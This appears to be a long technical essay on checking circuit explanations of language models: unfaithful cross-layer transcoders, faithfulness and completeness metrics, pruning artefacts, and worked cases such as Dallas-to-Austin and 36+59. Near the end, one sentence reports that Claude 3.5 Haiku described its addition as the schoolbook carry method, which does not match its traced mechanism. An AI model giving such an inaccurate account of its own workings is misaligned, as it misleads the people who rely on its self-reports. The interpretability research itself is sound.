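These results fit the shortcut explanation, but correctly merging repeated features would also move features into early layers. If the model computes "Copenhagen" in layer 1 and only amplifies it afterwards, a good cross-layer transcoder should place the feature in layer 1. We therefore can't tell from the distribution over layers whether the transcoder has removed copies or real steps.

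Their more specific example is the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Near the output, the per-layer graph contains one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that promotes present-tense verbs in lists. Moderately suppressing the verb features changed the answer to "selling". On a made-up licence, it also changed present-tense verbs to "-ing" forms. The verb features were active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts.

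The researchers found no counterpart to the verb group in the cross-layer graph. That graph's main features connected almost directly to features in the first two layers, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph suggested that the model uses general grammar and adds a memorised correction. The steering results are evidence that the verb features exist, but the true circuit is unknown, so the per-layer graph may contain steps that the model does not take.

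To check whether a cross-layer feature hides a step, an investigator can block what one layer passes to the next. In the Boolean network, the second layer can't compute the answer without reading e, f, g and h from the first. If two layers built the same feature in parallel from the same input, blocking the connection should affect the answer much less. This test cannot distinguish a new step from amplification, because an amplifying layer also needs the earlier signal. Comparing output directions helps, since an amplifying layer writes more of what it reads, while a new step usually writes something different.

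The same approach could show whether the Copenhagen path is missing a step. If cutting only the edges from the Denmark feature back to the Copenhagen features weakens the answer in the original model, the cross-layer graph has left out an interaction that contributes to the answer.

### Does a missing step matter?

One commenter on the Boolean experiment asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different answers, arguing that without them the only difference was in the explanation. The researchers replied that two methods can agree on every possible input and still work differently, as with multiplying by repeated addition and by the procedure taught in school. The commenter answered that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs.

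The commenter suggested testing the network on values other than 1 and −1, and an invented shortcut shows why this could work. Suppose four features each detect one of the combinations that make the expression true. The feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1 computes

ReLU((a − b + c − d) / 2 − 1)

The other three use the same formula with the signs changed. Their sum matches the network's output on all 16 training inputs. But if c = 0.5 and d = −0.5, with a and b as before, the network gives 0 and the shortcut gives 0.5. A missing step can therefore cause wrong predictions that no test on the original inputs would reveal. This is a hand-made shortcut, and the trained transcoder might behave differently.

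Another commenter pointed out that one layer is enough to compute the Boolean function, so a one-step transcoder could also count as correct. The researchers replied that the network they built uses two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the network solves the task. This seems right for circuit tracing, because if any function with the same outputs were acceptable, the graph would describe the task rather than the model.

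The same commenter found the licence example less convincing, because it might only show that one transcoder missed one feature. The researchers replied that missing middle-layer features was their point and that the training objective encourages it, but they acknowledged that they needed more cases. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

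The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, which would remove the discount for writing to many layers. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. So the discount may not be the main reason cross-layer transcoders favour early features, at least in that model.

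### A transcoder that memorises

Steps are not the only parts that a transcoder can merge. In Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, a transcoder merges three independent calculations into one. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on varied examples learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a new feature that activates on this example and produces all three outputs. The features that normally handle the three numbers no longer activated on it. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when three are.

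A graph for the repeated example would show one feature even though the model performs three separate calculations. The outputs match on that example but differ after a small change to the input. If the memorising feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs, lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 makes all three 0.9, while the model's own outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1.

Olah used this difference to improve the transcoder, adding a penalty when its Jacobian (matrix of derivatives) differed from the model's. This removed the memorising feature but slightly distorted some of the remaining features. Olah describes the results as preliminary, and an exact match might be hard to achieve in a real model because its neurons represent many concepts at once.

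Investigators should therefore perturb the parts of a supposed single feature separately. If a graph explains a familiar phrase with one feature, changing one word at a time may show that the model processes the words independently. Common phrases and standard texts such as licences need particular care because they are likely to appear repeatedly in a transcoder's training data.

### How many features count as one

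The number of features in a circuit depends partly on the dictionary. For the same language model, a small dictionary might have one feature for a concept such as "say 'during'", while a large one might have ten. Counting nodes therefore cannot establish how many parts the model uses.

Smaller dictionaries leave more of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that researchers instead need dictionaries with several levels, in which general and specific features can coexist. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries inside larger ones, are an attempt at this. An investigator could then test a broad "say 'during'" feature and examine its narrower versions only if they affect the answer differently.

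Some concepts may not divide into separate features. A model could represent shades of red along a curve, with each shade in a slightly different direction. A transcoder would approximate the curve with many features, each covering a short section. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that their two "red" features may be active together because they cover neighbouring parts of one curve. Olah regards this as a problem of simplicity, since the explanation stays accurate but gets longer.

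The curve also limits what comparing output directions can show. Features for neighbouring shades would have similar directions, but those at opposite ends might have quite different ones even though they represent the same quantity. If the investigator varied the shade in the prompt, activity would move gradually from one feature to the next, which they would not expect if the features were separate steps.

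A more useful count includes only quantities that the investigator can change separately, with different effects on the answer. "Dallas" and "Texas" count as two, because another Texan city can replace Dallas without changing the state. Seven Copenhagen features count as one if they always change together and only strengthen the same signal. The count depends on the prompts and the effects measured, so a cluster may be one unit for choosing a capital city and several for another task.

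## Judging the whole circuit against its rivals

After sorting the nodes, an investigator has a proposed circuit, a subgraph that should account for the behaviour. Even if each node is well chosen, the subgraph may leave out a mechanism the model also uses, or a quite different subgraph may work equally well. Some searches even find small, working circuits for behaviours the model doesn't have.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

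Wang and colleagues judged their circuit in GPT-2 small by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and later researchers have adapted these criteria. Behavioural faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own. The investigator ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the result, for example as a logit difference. Marks and colleagues normalise it:

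F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the intact model's score, m(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) is the score with everything ablated. For example, if these are 6, 5 and 1, faithfulness is (5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's score by the model's, which gives 5/6, or about 0.83. If m(∅) were 4, their ratio would be the same, but faithfulness would fall to 0.5.

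A circuit is complete if it and the full model respond alike when the investigator removes the same nodes from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the full model without K. This is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

A circuit is minimal if every node v in it matters in at least one context. For some subset K of the other nodes,

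|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)|

should be large. The subset K allows for redundancy, so two nodes that back each other up may both stay. In practice, investigators test only selected or random subsets.

A circuit that omits a backup can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose that an early node S feeds A and B, and that either A or B is enough to produce the answer. The proposed circuit contains S and A. With the same scores for the intact and the fully ablated model as before, the removals might give these invented results:

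| Removed | Circuit's score | Full model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 | 6 |
| A | 1 | 5.5 |
| S | 1 | 1 |
| S and A | 1 | 1 |

Faithfulness is (5.8 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.96, but removing A leaves the two scores 4.5 apart. Removing the whole circuit at once is a weak test because the behaviour can disappear even when the circuit is incomplete. In the last row, it disappears because B also depends on S.

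None of these scores directly tests whether a circuit follows the same steps as the model. The transcoder in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduced the Boolean network's outputs perfectly but skipped one of its two steps.

An average score can also hide failures on individual prompts. Researchers studied a circuit of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B for sentences like "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb. On many prompts the model barely preferred the right verb, so the denominator of F was close to zero and the scores were extreme. When the researchers kept only prompts with a logit difference above 4, about a third of the original 50,538, the average faithfulness of a circuit with roughly 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on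 the rest, so few prompts had a score near the average.

### The first checks on the scores

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that small changes in the ablation procedure can change a circuit's faithfulness a great deal. They list six choices that an investigator has to make:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or features
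- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. A node test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected head, including those outside the circuit.

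The replacement value even affects which task the circuit has to perform. For the sentences about Mary and John, researchers often take the replacement values from sentences with three different names. Those values still carry the information that the sentence should end with a name, so the circuit only has to find the right one. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

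Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much node and edge tests can differ. When they kept only the edges shared by several circuits for copying text in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 0.12. When they also kept every other outgoing connection of the same components, it rose to about 0.97. The gap was narrower in the four smaller Pythia models they tested, but still at least 0.22.

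Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Their equivalence test compares the circuit's score s(C) with the model's score s(M) on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should beat the other about equally often:

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < ε

where ε is a tolerance set in advance. The independence test removes the circuit from the model. If the remaining parts still do better on the prompts where the intact model does better, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.

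The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the new edges. Repeating this gives the typical effect of removing an irrelevant edge. An original edge counts as unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that people programmed by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
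| Induction (continuing a repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (Mary and John) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that fails the equivalence test may still be close to the model, because the test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. Passing only means that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with few prompts.

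The indirect-object circuit may have failed the minimality test partly because it includes backup heads, which can look unnecessary when the test removes one edge at a time. But some published circuits were clearly larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from each of two circuits with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

### Benchmarks since 2025

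*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes methods comparable by fixing the models, tasks and counterfactual prompts. In one part, each method has to find circuits of several sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. This prevents anyone from scoring well by reporting only the most favourable size. Methods that use attribution or learn a mask over the model's parts scored best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition that used the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions were also particularly effective.

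The method that does best on average may still do badly on a particular task. According to Makou and colleagues, a gradient method called EAP-IG had the best average performance on the benchmark. But on their copying task, for every model except the smallest, it recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99% with a circuit of the same size. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to reach about half of the models' accuracy. It scores each edge independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit.

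These benchmarks test whether a method finds the right parts of the model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that few benchmarks test whether the explanation of those parts is correct, and proposes one for explanations written by AI agents. A circuit could score well on *MIB* even if a researcher had mislabeled every node.

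### When a search invents a circuit

A small circuit is easier to understand, but it can be an artefact of the search. Suppose four nodes respond to male names and add 3, 2, −4 and −2 to the logit of the word "is". Together they lower the logit by 1, so the model doesn't answer "is". If a search ablates the last two, the first two raise the logit by 5. The search has then found a two-node circuit that answers "is" after male names, even though the intact model doesn't. In a graph with thousands of nodes, a search can choose from a huge number of such combinations.

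This problem is central to a debate about weight-sparse models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the parts responsible for particular tasks. These circuits were small, and many of their nodes corresponded to natural concepts.

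In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced these results but found that the circuits could misrepresent the model. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase made up of "when", a name, an action and a comma. He then replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. That is more than the roughly 10 nodes needed for the real task, but still very few.

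Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In a task with two names, one node detected the first person's gender in the pruned model, but in the original model its activation at the end of the prompt did not depend on the first name. In another circuit, a head that originally attended to the name spread its attention evenly over all the words after pruning. It still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.

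The clearest evidence comes from new prompts. Drori pruned a model on sentences with one man and one woman, where the right answer was the pronoun ("him" or "her") for the first person. On these sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. He ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low loss. He then tested those 77 circuits on sentences with two people of the same gender, where that shortcut always fails. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they had learned a rule that the model wasn't using.

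The rescaling before the logits can hide part of an ablation's effect. It also helps such small circuits work by amplifying the remaining nodes. When Drori froze the rescaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. Circuits from the larger of two models then did better on the same-gender sentences, but those from the smaller model did worse, so freezing doesn't solve the whole problem.

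These results are evidence against the pruning method, but Drori says they don't show whether training sparse models is a good idea. They also don't apply fully to the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues replaced the pruned activations with their means, while Drori replaced them with zero to get smaller circuits. He later suspected that means might have been more faithful, though using them would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for a simple pronoun task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests individual weights on all kinds of training text, so it doesn't rely on one narrow task.

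### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

A commenter on Drori's post had seen similar artefacts when pruning graphs made with another method, and proposed a stricter test. The investigator chooses the nodes to keep. An adversary, in practice an optimisation procedure, then decides which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave active, with the aim of making the loss as high as possible:

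worst-case loss = max over S of L(model with S ablated)

where S can be any set of nodes outside the circuit. In the example with four nodes, the adversary would leave the −4 and −2 active. The logit of "is" would then fall by 1 instead of rising by 5, which would expose the circuit as an artefact. If the nodes outside the circuit really don't matter, the adversary can do little harm.

An unrestricted adversary can also make a faithful circuit fail. Suppose that 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add 0.01 or −0.01 to the correct answer's logit, at random on each prompt. An adversary that chose different ablations for each prompt could leave only the 500 or so negative nodes active and lower the logit by 5. The commenter therefore restricts the adversary to one set of ablations per batch of prompts, so that most of this noise averages out.

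The adversary doesn't test completeness. A circuit that omits a backup passes because it gives the right answer whether or not the backup is active. Finding the backup requires removing nodes inside the circuit and comparing the circuit with the full model.

Drori expects attribution graphs to be less prone to these artefacts, because researchers prune them by influence rather than by how well the remaining nodes perform the task. He adds that someone should check this, for example by looking for graphs that make wrong predictions about new prompts. The advantage disappears if an investigator later tries different sets of nodes from the graph and keeps the one that performs best.

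The same risk arises when researchers choose nodes by testing them at extreme values. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the fewest neurons that, when held at fixed values, keep Gemma-2-2B's answer the same after small changes to the prompt. When the model classified the sentiment of film reviews, fixing 1.5 neurons on average preserved 92% of the answers. Fixing the three nodes that contributed most in circuit-tracer's attribution graph preserved only 46%, and fixing the top ten preserved 31%.

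But Yu and colleagues held each neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation. At that strength, one neuron may force an answer that the model normally reaches in another way. They warn that too large a factor can reduce the method to finding a single neuron's preferred output. They also strengthened the nodes from the attribution graph, but those nodes had not been chosen for how well they preserved the answer, as their own neurons had. The result shows that a very small set of neurons can control the output, but it gives little evidence of how the model normally produces it.

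### Error nodes in a circuit

A circuit of features may also depend on computation that it doesn't explain. The researchers who studied verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B tested this by ablating the error nodes for the residual stream. They replaced these nodes with their means at the last word, in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness dropped to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated and restored some of the most important features to their values from the intact run:

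| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top feature in layer 18, for a plural subject | No improvement |
| The top 25 in layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The top 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| The top 3 in each of layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The error nodes therefore contained information the model needed, and much of their effect seems to pass through a small group of later features. The circuit explains how the model uses those features to choose the verb, but only part of how the model computes them.

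The researchers suspected that the model builds some features gradually over several layers and that the autoencoders detect only the finished versions. The autoencoders may also have missed some ordinary intermediate features. The restoration experiment can't separate these explanations, because the restored values already include whatever the error nodes contributed in the intact run. It also doesn't rule out a separate path that runs only through the error nodes. For the last layer's error node, no group of restored features made up for the loss.

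The experiment covered a single behaviour and used autoencoders instead of transcoders, but it shows why the treatment of error nodes matters when scoring an attribution graph. The recorded errors can carry information about the answer. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 with the error nodes intact and 0.3 when they are ablated, its features explain much less than the higher score suggests, so an investigator should report both scores.

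### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a careful search may return a different circuit each time. Makou and colleagues studied this with a task in which the model sees a sequence of words, then unrelated words, then the beginning of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They ran ACDC three times on each of five word sets, four from different frequency ranges and one mixed. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

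In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency range. But in every model, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

Circuits for rare and common words also looked different, which might suggest that the model treats them differently. To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges unique to one condition. They defined transfer efficiency as the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions divided by the gain on that condition. If the unique edges are specialised, transfer efficiency should be far below 100%.

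| Model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Share of the circuit's accuracy that these edges keep | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4B, the edges unique to a condition raised accuracy by 0.76 on that condition and by 0.73 on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by only 0.01. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions also recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy, so two different sets of edges could recover the same missing accuracy.

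The pipeline can also detect real differences. Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules shared few edges, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

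The circuits may be interchangeable because the model contains several mechanisms that can each produce the answer. In that case, different circuits would each describe a real part of the model, since ACDC keeps only one of two backups.

The other explanation is that the model has one mechanism, but the method doesn't determine its exact edges. In that case, many edges contribute so little that small changes in the data decide which ones the search keeps. Makou and colleagues describe an extreme example from 2025, in which Méloux and colleagues studied networks tiny enough to check every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network without error and several interpretations for each circuit, with more of both in larger networks.

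The evidence from Pythia fits the second explanation somewhat better. Most of the edges found in only one condition scored so low on a separate gradient measure that a circuit of the same size would have left them out, while the heads known to copy were largely the same in all conditions. But the results don't rule out the existence of several real pathways, and Makou and colleagues leave that question open.

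Removing from the full model the edges that two rival circuits don't share could help to compare them. If removing either circuit's unique edges alone has little effect but removing both sets destroys the behaviour, the model has two paths that can replace each other. If the behaviour survives when both sets are removed, it doesn't depend on either set, or the model has a third path that neither search found.

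These circuits consist of heads and MLP layers, and nobody has yet shown whether circuits of features are equally interchangeable. Feature graphs depend on the autoencoder's random seed, which suggests that feature circuits could be. Pruning one attribution graph at many thresholds can't answer the question, because every version comes from the same transcoder.

### What to report

Other researchers can check a circuit only if the report describes the test as well as the result. It should include:

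- **The prompts.** State how the investigator chose them, how many they discarded, and how the circuit performs on prompts that played no part in the search. Some of these should make an obvious shortcut fail, like Drori's sentences with two people of the same gender.
- **The intervention.** Give the replacement value, the token positions, any frozen attention patterns or rescaling factors, and the treatment of error nodes. State whether the test kept whole nodes or only the selected edges. Makou and colleagues recommend the edge result as the main figure and the node result as an upper bound.
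- **The scores.** Give m(M), m(C) and m(∅) as well as the normalised faithfulness, show how the scores vary between prompts, and repeat the test for several circuit sizes.
- **The removals inside the circuit.** List the subsets K that the investigator removed from both the circuit and the full model. Without this, readers can't judge whether the circuit leaves out a backup.
- **The rivals.** Compare the circuit with random subgraphs of the same size, but don't stop there, since every one of the 75 Pythia circuits beat 100 random ones. The same search should also look for a circuit that gives an answer the model never gives. If it finds one of similar size, the original circuit's faithfulness is weak evidence.
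- **The repetitions.** Run the search at least three times on fresh prompts and report how often each edge appears. For models with a billion parameters or more, Makou and colleagues recommend at least five runs.

If several circuits do equally well, the report should present the edges they share as the main finding and list the others as alternatives.

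## Worked cases from graph to verdict

In the best-known published cases, researchers applied only some of the tests described so far. The results range from a well-supported chain of steps to a graph with no reported intervention. For each case, we can ask what the graph suggested, what the researchers changed in the model, how the model responded, and which structure that response supports.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

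Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer "Austin" by first working out the state or by recalling an answer memorised from similar sentences. The graph by Lindsey and colleagues contains a chain through "Texas", a direct path from "Dallas" to the answer, and a chain from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin".

The researchers inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

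The two chains therefore supply different information, one about the place and the other about the kind of answer. Neither is redundant, because the model loses the right answer when either one fails.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the change in the model's actual output as the most important evidence, because constrained patching guarantees some of the effects on other features.

The best evidence for the intermediate step is the swap in which "California" features replaced the "Texas" features and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers did not suppress "Dallas", yet the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" was too weak to preserve the original answer. But the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because a strong enough injection could overwhelm it. The researchers sometimes needed a stronger injection for places that aren't US states, and they suspect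 that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

To measure the shortcut, an investigator could clamp "Texas" and ablate "Dallas", but Lindsey and colleagues don't report this test.

The evidence supports a circuit of several steps in which "Texas" is a real intermediate step, along with a shortcut of unknown strength that bypasses it. As a group, the "Texas" features behave like a core node, at least while attention is frozen. It is unknown how many of them are needed to produce the answer.

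### The same question traced through neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the Dallas case on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of a transcoder. This removes the error nodes and the risk that a transcoder computes its output differently from the model.

RelP, the gradient method used to score the neurons, freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling divisors, as an attribution graph does. It also freezes the factor by which each neuron's activation function scales its input, so a single backward pass gives every neuron's contribution. Llama's MLP layers multiply pairs of signals, and RelP gives each signal half the credit so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

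For the Dallas question, they traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Did steering the group change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital" | 6 | Yes |
| "State" | 6 | No |
| "Dallas" | 2 | Yes |
| "Texas" | 2 | Yes |
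| "Say a capital" | 4 | Yes |
| "Say Austin" | 3 | Yes |

The researchers find it striking that these groups match those in Haiku, since the model and the units are different. But some of the match comes from their choosing the neurons by hand after seeing the earlier work. The labels also simplify what the neurons respond to. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the line between "Dallas" and "Texas" is less clear than it looks in the diagram.

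They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, as expected if the group identifies the state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, so the group isn't core by this measure. Other neurons may carry the same information, or these six may only activate alongside the word without affecting the answer. But the top answer is a coarse measure, because "Austin" could have become less likely and still ranked first.

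Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron, which the Haiku experiments on this prompt did not do. They took the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron promotes capitals, so the switch presumably happens as its activation approaches zero. If so, the neuron is core for most of these questions, and the result doesn't depend on an extreme setting.

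### About a hundred neurons for choosing a verb

The Dallas case followed a more systematic test on subject–verb agreement. For example, the verb after "The athlete that the managers like" has to be "does" instead of "do". For each of four kinds of sentence, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to rank the neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. The two sentences in each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural.

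They tested each circuit twice, once by mean-ablating every neuron outside it and once by mean-ablating the neurons inside it. They call the score from the second test completeness, although the test uses only one removal and Wang and colleagues' criterion uses many.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores in both directions. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates, and with RelP they were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.

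Mean ablation preserves the information that a verb comes next, because this is the same in every test sentence, and the measure compares only the singular and plural forms of one verb. The 100 neurons therefore determine which form the model uses, while other neurons may determine whether it uses a verb at all.

Removing the circuit as a whole also doesn't show which of its neurons are core.

### The sum 36 + 59

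Addition is easier to study than most behaviours because researchers can record a feature's response to every sum in a chosen range. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activations of features in Haiku over all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed that several labels they had inferred from text examples alone were wrong. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

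On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path computes the last digit. It runs from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to a feature for that combination, then to "the sum ends in 5". Other paths estimate the sum's approximate size, and the least precise of them combines "near 36" with "near 60" to reach "the sum is near 92". The last-digit and size paths then meet in features for a sum ending in 95.

The features in the middle work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup table features. A short argument explains why the model needs such a step. A feature's pre-activation p is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so

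p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't sum to 5. No single feature can therefore detect the sum from the two numbers. This makes the lookup features unlikely to be redundant with the input features, because they represent combinations that no input feature represents on its own.

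The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activations of one group at a time:

| Group reversed | Last-digit path | Approximate-size path | Answer (correct: 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | Suppressed | Mostly intact | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | Suppressed | Mostly intact | 91 |
| "About 30" or "about 59" | Intact | Suppressed | Single answer not reported |

The evidence supports two parallel paths that cooperate, each with its own intermediate steps. Damaging one path leaves the other working, so they aren't successive steps of one chain. They also aren't backups for each other, because neither path alone determines the exact sum.

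The two wrong answers also support this, because both still begin with 9. Reversing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 had a similar effect, spreading the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

Adding 9 to itself would explain the last digit of 98, but the same reasoning fails for 91. The graph predicted that the last digit would be wrong, but not which digit would appear, so the second result is a reason not to explain more detail than the graph predicted. If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, at least one of the two answers would fit the explanation by chance about 21% of the time.

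A swap gives a more specific prediction because it replaces the missing information. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which matches the explanation because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

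In the citation example, suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but the later sum features passed on enough of the change to alter the answer. An investigator who looked only at the feature's edge to the output would have underrated its effect.

When asked how it added the numbers, Haiku's answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is the method taught in schools but doesn't match the graph.

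### Greater-than in GPT-2

Researchers can also try circuit tracing on a behaviour they have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The known circuit is an imperfect standard because it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' statistical tests.

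Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 59% of the time. The researchers built the graph for the 1711 sentence and took the 16 features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. They then changed the starting year and calculated how strongly each feature directly promoted every possible ending year.

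The transcoder recovered features that promote later years, as in the known circuit, but their behaviour was less regular:

| Feature | Starting years for which it acts | Ending years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly the same for all | After 12, most strongly after 60 |
| 407684 | Nearly the same for all | After about 15 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
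| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

Feature 425104 ranks highest for the answer "18", but it can't make the comparison by itself. If a war began in 1790, the feature would promote 62 as well as 95, and other features would have to suppress 62. Feature 349410, by contrast, looks like a memorised response to one starting year. The neurons in the 2023 study depended on the starting year more consistently.

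Feature 402486 may help the model choose a plausible length for the war. It favours small numbers, which seems to work against the task, but the most likely answers on the 1711 prompt include 18 and 20, which are both small and correct. Feature 399423 may have a similar role, since 18 and 20 are also even. A graph traced from the most likely answers explains why the model gives those particular years high probability, which is a broader question than how it rules out years before 1711. Tracing the difference between a valid and an invalid year would come closer to isolating the greater-than rule.

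Goodfire interprets feature 399423 as a general representation of opposites, because it is also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons". This is speculative without an intervention to test it, and the feature could equally have two unrelated meanings.

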